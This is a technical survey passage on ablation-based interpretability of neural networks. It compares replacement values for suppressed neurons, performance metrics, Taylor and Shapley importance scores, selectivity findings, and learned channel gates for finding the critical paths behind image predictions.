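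In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2023) suppress a neuron by setting its activation to zero, because this comes closest to deleting the neuron and shrinking the weight matrices. Their networks recognise handwritten digits with 20 hidden neurons, whose activations lie between −1 and 1. They accept that zero can have undesirable consequences too, but they rule out the alternatives. Replacing an activation with a random number requires choosing a distribution and range, and the random values still spread through the network, so the neuron is not really disabled. Fixing the activation at 1 or −1 can give misleading results. If a neuron always outputs 1, forcing it to 1 has no effect and suggests that the neuron has no function, while forcing it to −1 might do a lot of harm.

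Hintze and Adami consider it a flaw that the test shows no effect for a neuron with constant output. For Li and Janson, this would be the correct result, because a constant carries no information about the input. The disagreement is about whether supplying a constant counts as a function. It does if the goal is to shrink a network by deleting filters without adjusting any biases, but not if the goal is to find where the network recognises dogs.

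Normalisation layers are another reason to doubt that zero is neutral. Many language models divide the vector at each position by its root mean square before a layer uses it, so zeroing one dimension rescales all the others. For example, a vector with the entries 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a root mean square of about 5.1, so each small entry becomes about 0.2. If the first entry is zeroed, the root mean square falls to about 0.87 and the small entries become about 1.15, nearly six times as large as before. The effect can be severe in language models with massive activations, which are a few hidden dimensions whose values are far larger than the rest.

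In image networks, the difficulty is more often batch normalisation, which after training turns a value $v$ into $\gamma (v - m)/s + \beta$, using four fixed numbers per channel. If a filter's output is set to zero before this step, the result is the constant $\beta - \gamma m / s$, which may not be zero. The original VGG-16 has no batch normalisation, but for networks that use it, researchers should report whether they zero the output before or after this step.

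Critics also object that zeroing creates combinations of activations that never occurred in training, so later layers may respond incoherently. Li and Janson share this worry but think the objection is too broad. The other neurons in a layer usually almost determine a neuron's value, so nearly any replacement produces a new combination. Even replacing a value with its mean can do this. In the two-channel example, the mean of $a$ is 0.5, a value that $a$ never takes. A new combination is harmless if later layers compute the same thing from it as from the original.

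One could also train a network to treat zero as neutral. Dropout, a training technique that sets random units to zero, has roughly this effect. Li and Janson agree that zeroing a unit in such a network accurately measures the effect of deleting it. But retraining produces a different network from the one under study. Dropout also tends to make several units perform the same function, which reduces the damage from losing any one of them.

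### How much the choice changes the results

Li and Janson measured the differences in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". They replaced one head or block at a time and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

| Replacement | Average KL divergence | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
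|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. By Li and Janson's reasoning, most of the damage from zeroing is therefore due to spoofing. The choice of replacement value also affects which components look important. Zeroing's ranking of the components has the lowest rank correlation with the ranking from counterfactuals. This counts against zeroing only if counterfactuals are a good reference. Li and Janson regard them as the best of the earlier methods where suitable altered inputs exist.

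The differences are often smaller when researchers remove a set they have already selected as important. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call zero "an arbitrary value to the model", but their conclusions also held for the mean. They tested five language models on six tasks and used two ranking methods to choose MLP neurons for each task. Accuracy drops under zero and the mean had a correlation of 0.86 for one ranking method and 0.80 for the other. With the first method, removing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy more than removing a matched random set did, and the difference between the two drops was 49% of the intact accuracy for both zero and the mean. With the second method, the difference was 50% for zero and 45% for the mean.

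The chosen sets looked more task-specific when the neurons' outputs were replaced with the mean instead of zero. With the first ranking method, removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on that task more than removing another task's neurons did, by 29.4 points with zero and 36.1 points with the mean. With the second method, the gap rose from 26.8 to 30.7 points. This is consistent with zeroing adding some general damage that has little to do with the task.

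Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the outputs of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6% when the replacement was zero and 36.3% when it was the mean. The standard deviations were 6.8 and 5.9, so the difference could be due to chance. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and found that the first layer's MLP was the most important for recalling facts with either replacement, although the sizes of the effects differed.

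Replacing values with zero or with their mean has nearly the same effect when the mean is close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) replaced weights instead of activations, and the mean of a whole weight matrix was tiny compared with the weights it replaced. The median gap in KL divergence between the two methods was 0.008 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 2%. The two methods may not agree for channels after a ReLU, because their activations cannot be negative and their mean is above zero unless they are always inactive.

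The choice of replacement value matters far more when testing what a set can do by itself than when testing the effect of removing it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the GPT-2 small design and picked out a set of MLP neurons and attention channels for each prediction. Removing the set changed 81% of predictions when its values were replaced with zero, 74% with the mean and 75% with resampled values. Keeping only the set and replacing everything else preserved 33% of predictions with zero, but only 5% with the mean and 3% with resampled values. Oskin attributes this to many components that lower the logit of the predicted word. Zeroing everything outside the set removes their effect, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model. A set that seems to be a preserving subnetwork when everything else is zeroed may therefore succeed largely because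 those components are gone.

### Accuracy, logits and KL divergence

Whether a subnetwork counts as critical can depend as much on how performance is measured as on what replaces the suppressed channels. Suppose the intact network gives the correct category a logit of 4 and the only other category a logit of 2. The table shows four possible results of suppression.

| Logits (correct, other) | Fall in correct logit | Probability of correct category | Answer | KL divergence |
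|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 (intact) | 0 | 0.88 | right | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 3 | 0.88 | right | 0 |
| 4, 3.5 | 0 | 0.62 | right | 0.17 |
| 4, 4.5 | 0 | 0.38 | wrong | 0.55 |
| 7, 2 | −3 | 0.99 | right | 0.24 |

The correct logit can fall without affecting the prediction, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In the second row, both logits fall by 3 and the prediction stays the same. In the fourth row, the correct logit hasn't moved, but the answer is now wrong. The gap between the two logits is a better measure because it stays the same in the second row and changes in the fourth.

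Accuracy reflects only the fourth row, and it counts a near miss the same as a confident mistake. In Li and Janson's example with two inputs, suppose the component takes its value from one of the inputs at random. Accuracy is then 50%, the same as if the classifier had lost the information and guessed, but the average KL divergence is infinite in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Accuracy is also unsuitable for finding the optimal constant by gradient descent, because a small change in the constant usually changes none of the answers.

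KL divergence from the intact network's output also rises when the network improves. In the last row of the table, suppression raises the probability of the correct answer, yet the divergence is 0.24. Li and Janson prefer this measure partly because a full set of probabilities contains more information than a single correct label, so they need fewer examples. They also want to prevent a subnetwork from beating the intact network at the task, which can happen when the score depends on the correct labels. Their measure can show whether a set of channels affects the network's behaviour, but showing that the network performs worse without the set also requires measuring accuracy or cross-entropy on the correct labels.

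## Ranking single channels by the damage their removal does

The most direct way to look for critical channels is to remove each channel in turn and compare the damage. This requires the trained network and a validation set, which is a collection of labelled images not used in training. The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the intact network on the validation set and record its accuracy, both overall and for each class of images.
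2. Suppress one channel and run the same images again.
3. Record the drop in overall accuracy and the drop for each class.
4. Restore the channel and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next one.
5. After the last channel, sort them all by the drop of interest.

If every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops in each class's accuracy. A network that can no longer recognise just one of 1,000 classes, with its accuracy on the others unchanged, therefore loses at most 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy.

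The ranking takes one run for each channel and one for the intact network. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels and ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so the network has to process about 211 million images. Researchers can save some of this work by reusing the activations of the layers before the suppressed channel, which stay the same. They can also use fewer images. Pramod and Arun (2020), in *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations*, ranked the units in the second of VGG-16's three fully connected layers with only 20 images, all of which the intact network classified correctly. Accuracy on so few images is too coarse for a ranking, so they used the average change in the probability of the correct class:

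$$\delta(k) = \frac{1}{20} \sum_{j=1}^{20} \big|\, p_j - p_j^{(-k)} \,\big|$$

where $p_j$ is the intact network's probability for the correct class of image $j$, and $p_j^{(-k)}$ is the probability without unit $k$. Because of the absolute value, a unit also scores highly if the network becomes more confident of the right answers without it. The score thus measures influence on the output, which isn't always the same as damage.

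### Estimating the damage from a gradient

Training relies on gradients, the rates at which the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) changes with each number in the network. Gradients also give an estimate of what every removal would do, without removing anything. Let $L(a)$ be the loss on one image as a function of a single activation $a$. A first-order Taylor approximation extends this curve as a straight line from the current value of $a$ to zero:

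$$L(0) \approx L(a) - a\,\frac{dL}{da}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |L(a) - L(0)| \approx \left| a\,\frac{dL}{da} \right|.$$

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) proposed this score because it takes less computation than ranking filters by actually removing them. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the same derivation and notes that an existing score for single weights has the same form, with the weight in place of the activation. The idea dates back to the 1980s, when Mozer and Smolensky estimated a unit's relevance from the slope $a \cdot dL/da$.

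The score for a whole channel is the absolute value of the sum of the products at all positions. A single backward pass, the computation that produces gradients in training, computes the gradients for every channel in the network, so each image needs one forward and one backward pass instead of 4,224 extra runs. Any smooth output $f$, such as a logit, can replace the loss, which gives the score $|a \cdot df/da|$. This method does not work with accuracy because accuracy changes only in jumps.

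The estimate fails when the curve bends between $a$ and zero. Three simple functions show how far off it can be.

| Function | Current $a$ | Actual change when $a$ becomes 0 | Taylor estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a)$ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| $\max(0, a - 2)$ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $\ln(1 + e^{-a})$ | 5 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The first function is flat at $a = 3$, so its gradient is zero even though removal takes the output from 1 to 0. The second is a ReLU unit that shuts off when $a$ falls to 2. Further reductions don't change its output, but the straight-line estimate keeps falling. The third is the two-class cross-entropy, where $a$ is the correct logit's lead over the other. At a lead of 5, the correct class has a probability above 99%, the loss is nearly flat, and the estimate is about a twentieth of the true change. The score can therefore badly underrate a channel on images that the network classifies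 with high confidence, even when that confidence depends on the channel.

The approximation also assumes that the effects of several removals add up. In the three-channel network, the gradient for each duplicate is zero, so the estimate for removing both is zero, although that removal ruins the network. The score estimates the effect of zeroing because the straight line runs to zero. Estimating the effect of a different replacement value $r$ requires multiplying the gradient by $a - r$ instead of $a$.

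### Are selective channels more important?

Researchers have also looked for properties of a channel that predict how much damage its removal would do, without having to remove it. Meyes and colleagues compared each unit's incoming weights before and after training in 20 small networks that recognise digits. Removing the units whose weights had moved furthest from their random starting distribution tended to do the most damage. Selectivity seems an even more natural predictor, because a network would seem to need a channel that responds to one class and hardly at all to the others in order to recognise that class.

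Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this idea with the index

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation for all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They removed units from three kinds of network and measured the effect on the test loss. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. In later layers they found no relationship, and in a 50-layer network for ImageNet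 selective channels again did no more damage than the others. Replacing selectivity with mutual information, which also credits a unit for information about several classes, gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods which explain a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance is a poor measure of a channel's importance. They removed single channels from AlexNet and ResNet18, two image classifiers, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a channel that responded to beds from AlexNet's last convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Averaged over 365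 classes, those two drops come to about 0.1 points, half of the overall loss. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10% for at least one class, yet removing any single channel in the layers they tested lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%.

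Judging a removal by the worst-hit of 365 classes makes any removal look harmful. Places has 200 validation images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by half a percentage point, and even a removal that changed answers at random would lower accuracy more for some classes than others. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, set one coordinate to zero and rotated the result back. This removes a random mixture of channels instead of a single one. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy this way than when a single channel was removed, so the damage to particular classes isn't just a result of picking the largest drop.

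They also confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it did more damage to the worst-hit class. The sum of a filter's absolute weights correlated with both kinds of damage. To see whether selectivity also indicates which class will suffer most, they trained a simple classifier on the channels of three AlexNets and tested it on those of two others. It predicted the worst-hit class correctly for 38% of the channels, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

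The two sets of results are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but there is still disagreement about whether selective channels deserve special attention. They do for anyone studying one class, since losing that class would hardly change overall accuracy. However, selectivity is a poor way to find the channels that the whole network depends on.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) instead changed the training to reward or penalise selectivity. Penalising it raised the test accuracy of a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet by over 2%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 didn't lower accuracy, and removing almost all of it lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every case. These experiments show that a network can learn to classify without selective channels. They don't contradict Zhou and colleagues,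 whose networks had learned to use such channels and did worse on some classes when those channels were removed.

### Networks that memorise

The damage from a removal also depends on how well the network has learned the task. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on images after shuffling different fractions of the labels, which the networks could then get right only by memorising them. They then removed units one after another in random order and measured accuracy on the training images, averaging over ten orders. The more labels they had shuffled, the sooner accuracy generally fell. They argue that memorising uses more of a network's capacity than learning a rule does, so a random removal is more likely to hit a unit the network uses.

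The same pattern appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. In another 192 networks with varying training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. In networks trained to classify digits, dropout protected against removals only up to the share of units it had switched off during training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated much faster than the others.

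A ten-point drop may therefore be unusual in one network and ordinary in another, which is another reason to compare a chosen set of channels with random sets from the same network. Morcos and colleagues also found that replacing channels with their mean did more damage than setting them to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. Li and Janson found the opposite for GPT-2 small, so neither replacement is less damaging in general.

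### Units that matter to one class

Meyes and colleagues found both general and specialised units in their digit network. Removing the most important unit lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by about 30 on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 on the others. Removing another unit lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly by ruining recognition of the digit 1. Removing a third lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7. A ranking by overall drop puts the unit specialised for 1s below units with broader effects, even though someone interested only in 1s would put it near the top.

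They also removed units in pairs, which revealed duplicates that single removal misses. With both units of one pair removed, the network misclassified more than half of the 6s, but it classified those same 6s correctly when either unit remained. In VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16, they removed groups of filters with similar weights instead of single filters, so that near-duplicates were removed together. Removing 10% of a layer's filters this way did far more damage in two of the deeper layers than elsewhere, so a filter's position in the network matters as well as its response.

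Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, give the clearest example of a small set of channels that one class depends on. They removed each of the 512 channels in turn from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places, and ranked the channels separately for each scene class. The four most important channels for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed sets of channels from the top or bottom of the ranking and measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, on a balanced test where guessing scores 50%.

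| Channels removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, these balanced scores mean that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts when intact and only about 7% without the 20 channels. Those 20 channels are also nearly enough to recognise ski resorts, since removing the other 492 lowers the score by only 3.7 points. They are therefore both a critical set and nearly a preserving set for this class, but only within one layer, because all the earlier layers stay intact.

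The ski resort pattern also held on average across all 365 classes. Removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by just 3.6%. Bau and colleagues ranked the channels on training images and measured the damage on separate validation images. They compared the most important channels with the least important ones, not with random ones, but Zhou and colleagues had already made the random comparison in AlexNet. When they repeatedly removed the channel whose loss would further reduce accuracy on a class the most, five removals lowered that accuracy by about 28% and ten by over 40%, while random removals made a negligible difference.

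Bau and colleagues also help explain why a channel's selectivity for a class is a poor guide to its overall importance. In their network, the channels that mattered to many classes were the ones that best matched a recognisable object or material. For example, a snow detector is useful for recognising ski resorts and other snowy scenes, so it can matter to several classes without being very selective for any one.

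However, how closely a unit matches a recognisable image property doesn't always predict how important it is. Prokott and Fleming (2022), in *Identifying specular highlights*, trained a network to find the bright reflections on glossy surfaces in computer-generated images. They compared each unit's response with seven groups of image properties, including edges, brightness gradients and surface shape. They then removed the units one by one and measured the network's loss on 15,000 images and its agreement with human judgements at 720 selected points. A unit's similarity to any group of properties explained at most 3% of the variance in damage ($R^2 = 0.03$).

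Prokott and Fleming take this to mean that the network depends about equally on all the types of unit. The figure would also be low if each type contained a few essential units and many superfluous ones. They had reason to suspect redundancy, because many units responded to similar properties and some pruned versions of the network agreed better with people even after losing more than half of the connections between layers. If units are redundant, removing them one at a time would give low scores to whole groups that the network needs.

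### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value deals with duplicates by measuring what a channel contributes to many partial networks, and not only to the complete one. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group fairly among its members. Let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the channels in $S$ are working, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ channels. The value of channel $i$ is

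$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The numerator is the improvement from adding channel $i$ to the set $S$, and the denominator is the number of sets of that size. Equivalently, one can switch the channels on one at a time in random order, measure how much performance improves when $i$ comes on, and average over all orders.

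In the three-channel network, let $V$ be 1 if the network works and 0 if it doesn't. The network starts to work as soon as $c_3$ and one of the duplicates are on.

| Order of switching on | Channel that makes the network work |
|---|---|
| $c_1, c_2, c_3$ | $c_3$ |
| $c_2, c_1, c_3$ | $c_3$ |
| $c_1, c_3, c_2$ | $c_3$ |
| $c_2, c_3, c_1$ | $c_3$ |
| $c_3, c_1, c_2$ | $c_1$ |
| $c_3, c_2, c_1$ | $c_2$ |

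The Shapley value is therefore 2/3 for $c_3$ and 1/6 for each duplicate, whereas single removal gives the duplicates zero. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the Shapley value to image classifiers because it is the only way of dividing the network's performance among its channels that has three properties they wanted. A channel that never changes performance gets zero. Two channels interchangeable in every partial network get the same value. If performance is the sum of two scores, such as accuracy on two sets of images, a channel's value is the sum of its values for each.

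These properties don't guarantee that a group of duplicates will rank highly. With $k$ duplicates instead of two, a duplicate makes the network work only if $c_3$ is switched on first and that duplicate second, so each gets $1/\big(k(k+1)\big)$. For ten duplicates that is 1/110, while $c_3$ gets 10/11. Losing all ten would be as damaging as losing $c_3$, but a ranking would place each of them far below it.

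Calculating the values exactly requires evaluating every possible subset of filters, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated them by sampling. They started with the intact network, removed filters one at a time in random order, and credited each filter with the resulting drop in performance. To remove a filter, they fixed its output at its mean instead of zero.

- They averaged over a sample of random orders instead of all of them.
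- Once accuracy had fallen below a fixed floor, they gave all the remaining filters in that order a contribution of zero. Randomly removing about 10% of the filters was enough to break Inception-v3, so this saved most of the work.
- They kept a range of plausible values for each filter and went on testing only those that might or might not belong to the top 100. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, this needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling did and produced almost the same ranking.

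Even so, ranking the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Removing the top 10 filters cut accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, and removing the top 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference, but this comparison somewhat overstates the ranking's advantage. The top filters came disproportionately from the early layers, so random filters drawn from the same layers would have done more damage.

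Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters for single classes, leaving out the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy. For the four classes they present (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing 40 filters nearly always stopped the network from recognising the class, while its overall accuracy stayed the same. Their ranking found damaging filters more effectively than rankings by single removal, weight size or response strength. For carousels, accuracy fell to 20% without their top 10 filters, compared with 64% without the top 10 by neuron conductance, a gradient-based score. Each class had only 25 test images, so the difference is between 5 and 16 carousels recognised.

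A filter's Shapley value can also be negative, which means that the filter makes performance worse on average. Ghorbani and Zou used this to repair a SqueezeNet that classified faces by gender and made many mistakes on Black women. They computed each filter's value for accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin colour, then removed the filters with the most negative values. On faces not used for the ranking, accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original collection of faces dropped slightly.

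A second SqueezeNet, trained with dropout on its filters, had Shapley values more concentrated around zero, as one would expect if more filters contribute to each function. Removing its highest-ranked filters did less damage than in the first network, but removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

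## Learning channel gates for a single image

Wang and colleagues look for a separate set of critical channels for each image, because a ranking over a whole test set, or even one class, does not show which channels the network used for a particular image. Their method, Distillation Guided Routing, gives each channel an adjustable number and trains these numbers on that image alone, keeping the network's weights fixed. The channels still switched on after training form the image's critical data routing path.

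### The objective

The adjustable number is a gate, $\lambda_k$, that multiplies the whole feature map of channel $k$. A gate of 0 suppresses the channel, values between 0 and 1 weaken it, 1 leaves it unchanged, and values above 1 amplify it. VGG-16 needs 4,224 gates, one for each channel in its 13 convolutional layers. *DRNet* (2019), which reuses the method with the same settings, places each gate directly after the ReLU.

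For an image $x$, let $p_i$ be the intact network's probability for category $i$, and let $q_i(\Lambda)$ be its probability when the gates have the values $\Lambda$. Training looks for the gates that solve

$$\min_{\Lambda}\; -\sum_i p_i \log q_i(\Lambda) \;+\; \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k| \qquad \text{subject to } \lambda_k \geq 0.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy to the network's original prediction, which is lowest when the gated network gives the same probabilities as the intact one. The second is the L1 norm of the gates multiplied by $\gamma = 0.05$, which penalizes every open gate. Its slope is 0.05 however small a gate is, so it can lower the gate all the way to zero. A penalty on the squares of the gates would weaken as the gates shrank and would leave many of them small but open.

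The first term comes from distillation, a way of training a small network to imitate a large one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the small network learns from the large one's probabilities for all categories. The method softens these probabilities by dividing the logits by a "temperature", and adds a term that rewards correct answers. Wang and colleagues use neither the temperature nor the added term. Because their objective contains no correct labels, the gates also learn to preserve the network's mistakes, such as classifying a wolf as a dog.

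The constraint $\lambda_k \geq 0$ prevents gates from reversing the sign of a channel. After a ReLU, later layers receive only nonnegative values, and Wang and colleagues expected negative ones to disturb the network so much that they could learn little about the original from the result. They also wanted most gates to be near zero because they considered sparse models easier to interpret.

### Thirty steps of training

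All gates start at 1. The method takes 30 steps of gradient descent on the same image, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9. After each step, it clips every gate to between 0 and 10. Among the steps that leave the top prediction unchanged, it keeps the gates with the lowest loss. If there are no such steps, it resets all gates to 1, so the whole network counts as the path for that image.

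One update works as follows. Let $L$ be the cross-entropy term. In the form of momentum that PyTorch, a widely used software library, describes in its documentation, each gate has a velocity $v_k$ that accumulates past gradients:

$$g_k = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda_k} + \gamma\,\text{sign}(\lambda_k), \qquad v_k \leftarrow 0.9\,v_k + g_k, \qquad \lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k - 0.1\,v_k.$$

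When a gate is 1, the derivative $\partial L / \partial \lambda_k$ is the sum, over all positions of the channel, of the activation times its gradient. This is the Taylor score from the previous section without the absolute value. Gate training recalculates a score of this kind after every small change to the network, so it can respond to interactions between channels that a single calculation misses.

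At the first step, however, the score is zero for every channel. With all gates at 1, $q$ equals $p$, so the cross-entropy is at its minimum and its slope is zero. Only the penalty acts, so $g_k = 0.05$ and every gate falls from 1 to 0.995, whether its channel is indispensable or dead. The gates begin to differ at the second step. The first step scaled down the output of each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers by 0.5%, which without biases would shrink the logits by about 6%. This makes the network less confident, and the cross-entropy now counteracts the penalty on gates whose channels support the prediction.

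Suppose a network has three channels and two categories, and the predicted category's lead in logits is $3\lambda_1 - \lambda_2 + 0 \cdot \lambda_3$. Channel 1 supports the prediction, channel 2 opposes it and channel 3 is dead. In the intact network, the lead is 2 and the predicted category has a probability of 0.88.

| Step | Gate 1 (supports) | Gate 2 (opposes) | Gate 3 (dead) | Probability of the prediction |
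|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 26 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

Gate 2 closes first, because channel 2 works against the answer and weakening it restores some of the lost confidence. The penalty alone lowers gate 3, which reaches zero at step 29. Gate 1 stays open, but at only 0.57, because a weaker channel 1 is enough once channel 2 is gone. The answer depends only on channel 1, so the size of a gate doesn't measure how much of the prediction its channel is responsible for.

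In the table, a gate that the cross-entropy never affects closes just before the end of the 30 training steps. It would still be at 0.17 after 25 steps, and without momentum it would be at 0.85 after all 30. The size of a path therefore depends partly on the number of steps, the learning rate and $\gamma$. Wang and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.05$ because it balanced performance against sparsity in their experiments.

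Because every gate starts at 1, two exact duplicate channels, with the same activations and the same outgoing weights, receive equal gradients at every step, so both stay open or both close. A greedy search could keep one and discard the other. Treating duplicates alike helps in finding critical sets, because suppressing only one leaves the other's contribution in place.

Khakzar and colleagues tested the gates' starting values on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images. They compared the top 10% of units selected when the gates started at 1 with those selected when the gates started at random values between 0 and 1. When the gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected units had been dead on the image in the intact network. When they started at random values, the selected units overlapped much less with the originally active ones. A dead unit can enter a path because weakening other channels may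 activate it.

### How much of the network remains

Wang and colleagues ran the method on all 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set and compared it with two simpler methods, which rank an image's channels by the size of either their weights or their activations. Both simpler methods remove the lowest-ranked 2% of channels in each round and stop as soon as the top prediction changes. In a supplement, they repeated the comparison on AlexNet and on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with residual connections. They call the fraction of channels kept "sparsity", so a lower figure means a smaller path.

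| Network | Method | Kept fraction | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Intact | 100% | 89.99% |
| | Weight size | 89.23% | 85.42% |
| | Activation size | 88.77% | 84.85% |
| | Learned gates | 13.51% | 88.54% |
| AlexNet | Intact | 100% | 78.65% |
| | Weight size | 93.20% | 73.68% |
| | Activation size | 88.13% | 71.71% |
| | Learned gates | 22.43% | 77.21% |
| ResNet-50 | Intact | 100% | 92.58% |
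| | Activation size | 72.32% | 87.32% |
| | Learned gates | 12.02% | 89.14% |

In VGG-16, the average path contains about 571 of the 4,224 channels. In ResNet-50, the gates are only at the outputs of its 16 blocks, so the 12.02% is a share of those output channels and excludes the channels inside the blocks.

The table omits top-1 accuracy because every method must keep the intact network's top prediction for every image, so they all match its accuracy, which is 70.79% for VGG-16. Top-5 accuracy can change because the other four categories can differ. Learned gates lowered it by about 1.4 points in VGG-16 and AlexNet and by 3.4 points in ResNet-50. The simpler methods lowered it more, even though they kept several times as many channels. Wang and colleagues attribute the learned gates' smaller loss to the distillation term, which takes all the categories into account.

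The comparison favors the gates, though. The simpler methods stop at the first changed prediction, which in VGG-16 came after about six rounds on average, whereas gate training can continue past a wrong prediction and recover. The simpler methods also cannot restore a channel they have removed or adjust the strength of those that remain, and ranking channels by weight size doesn't take the image into account. A ranking by Taylor score would have been a stronger baseline because it uses the gradient of the output, as the gates do, but Wang and colleagues did not include one.

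The fallback had little influence on these averages. It resets all of an image's gates to 1, which makes the kept fraction 100%, and a few such images would make the fractions vary widely. Wang and colleagues report 13.51 ± 4.19% for VGG-16. If 4.19% is the standard deviation across images, at most about 0.24% of the images had a kept fraction of 100%.

### Preserving a prediction with amplified channels

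Wang and colleagues define critical channels by the damage that suppressing them does, but they train the gates to find a preserving set, a small set of channels that reproduces the original prediction. As in the three-channel network, such a set may include channels that the network can lose without harm. Khakzar and colleagues later raised a similar objection, that channels can preserve a prediction without being critical to it.

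A path isn't quite a preserving set either, because gates can exceed 1. Suppose two channels contribute 1.1 and 0.9 to the predicted category's lead, for a total of 2. With both gates at 1, the penalty is 2. Closing the second gate and raising the first to 1.82 gives the same lead with a penalty of 1.82, which is better under the objective. But if we switch off the second channel and keep the first at normal strength, the lead falls to 1.1 and the probability of the prediction falls from 0.88 to 0.75.

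Wang and colleagues allow gates above 1 so that the remaining channels can compensate for the change in the activations that later layers receive. Some adjustment may be unavoidable when 13.5% of the channels have to supply sums that the whole layer used to supply. The accuracies in the table are therefore for channels at their adjusted strengths. Wang and colleagues point out that applying a threshold turns the gates into a mask of zeros and ones, but they do not report how the network performs with only that mask. They argue that the gate values contain more information than a mask because they also give the channels' relative weights.

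### Suppressing the channels on the path

To test whether the channels meet the definition of critical, Wang and colleagues returned to the original network. For each image, they set some channels on its path to zero and left all others at full strength. They did this in two orders, starting with either the channels that had the largest gates or those that had the smallest.

Suppressing the 1% of the path with the largest gates lowered VGG-16's top-1 accuracy by 33.84 points, from 70.79% to 36.95%, and its top-5 accuracy by 26.92 points, to 63.07%. One percent of an average path is between five and six channels, or 0.13% of all the channels in the network. Suppressing them turned at least 48% of the correct top-1 answers into wrong ones. Suppressing the whole path reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

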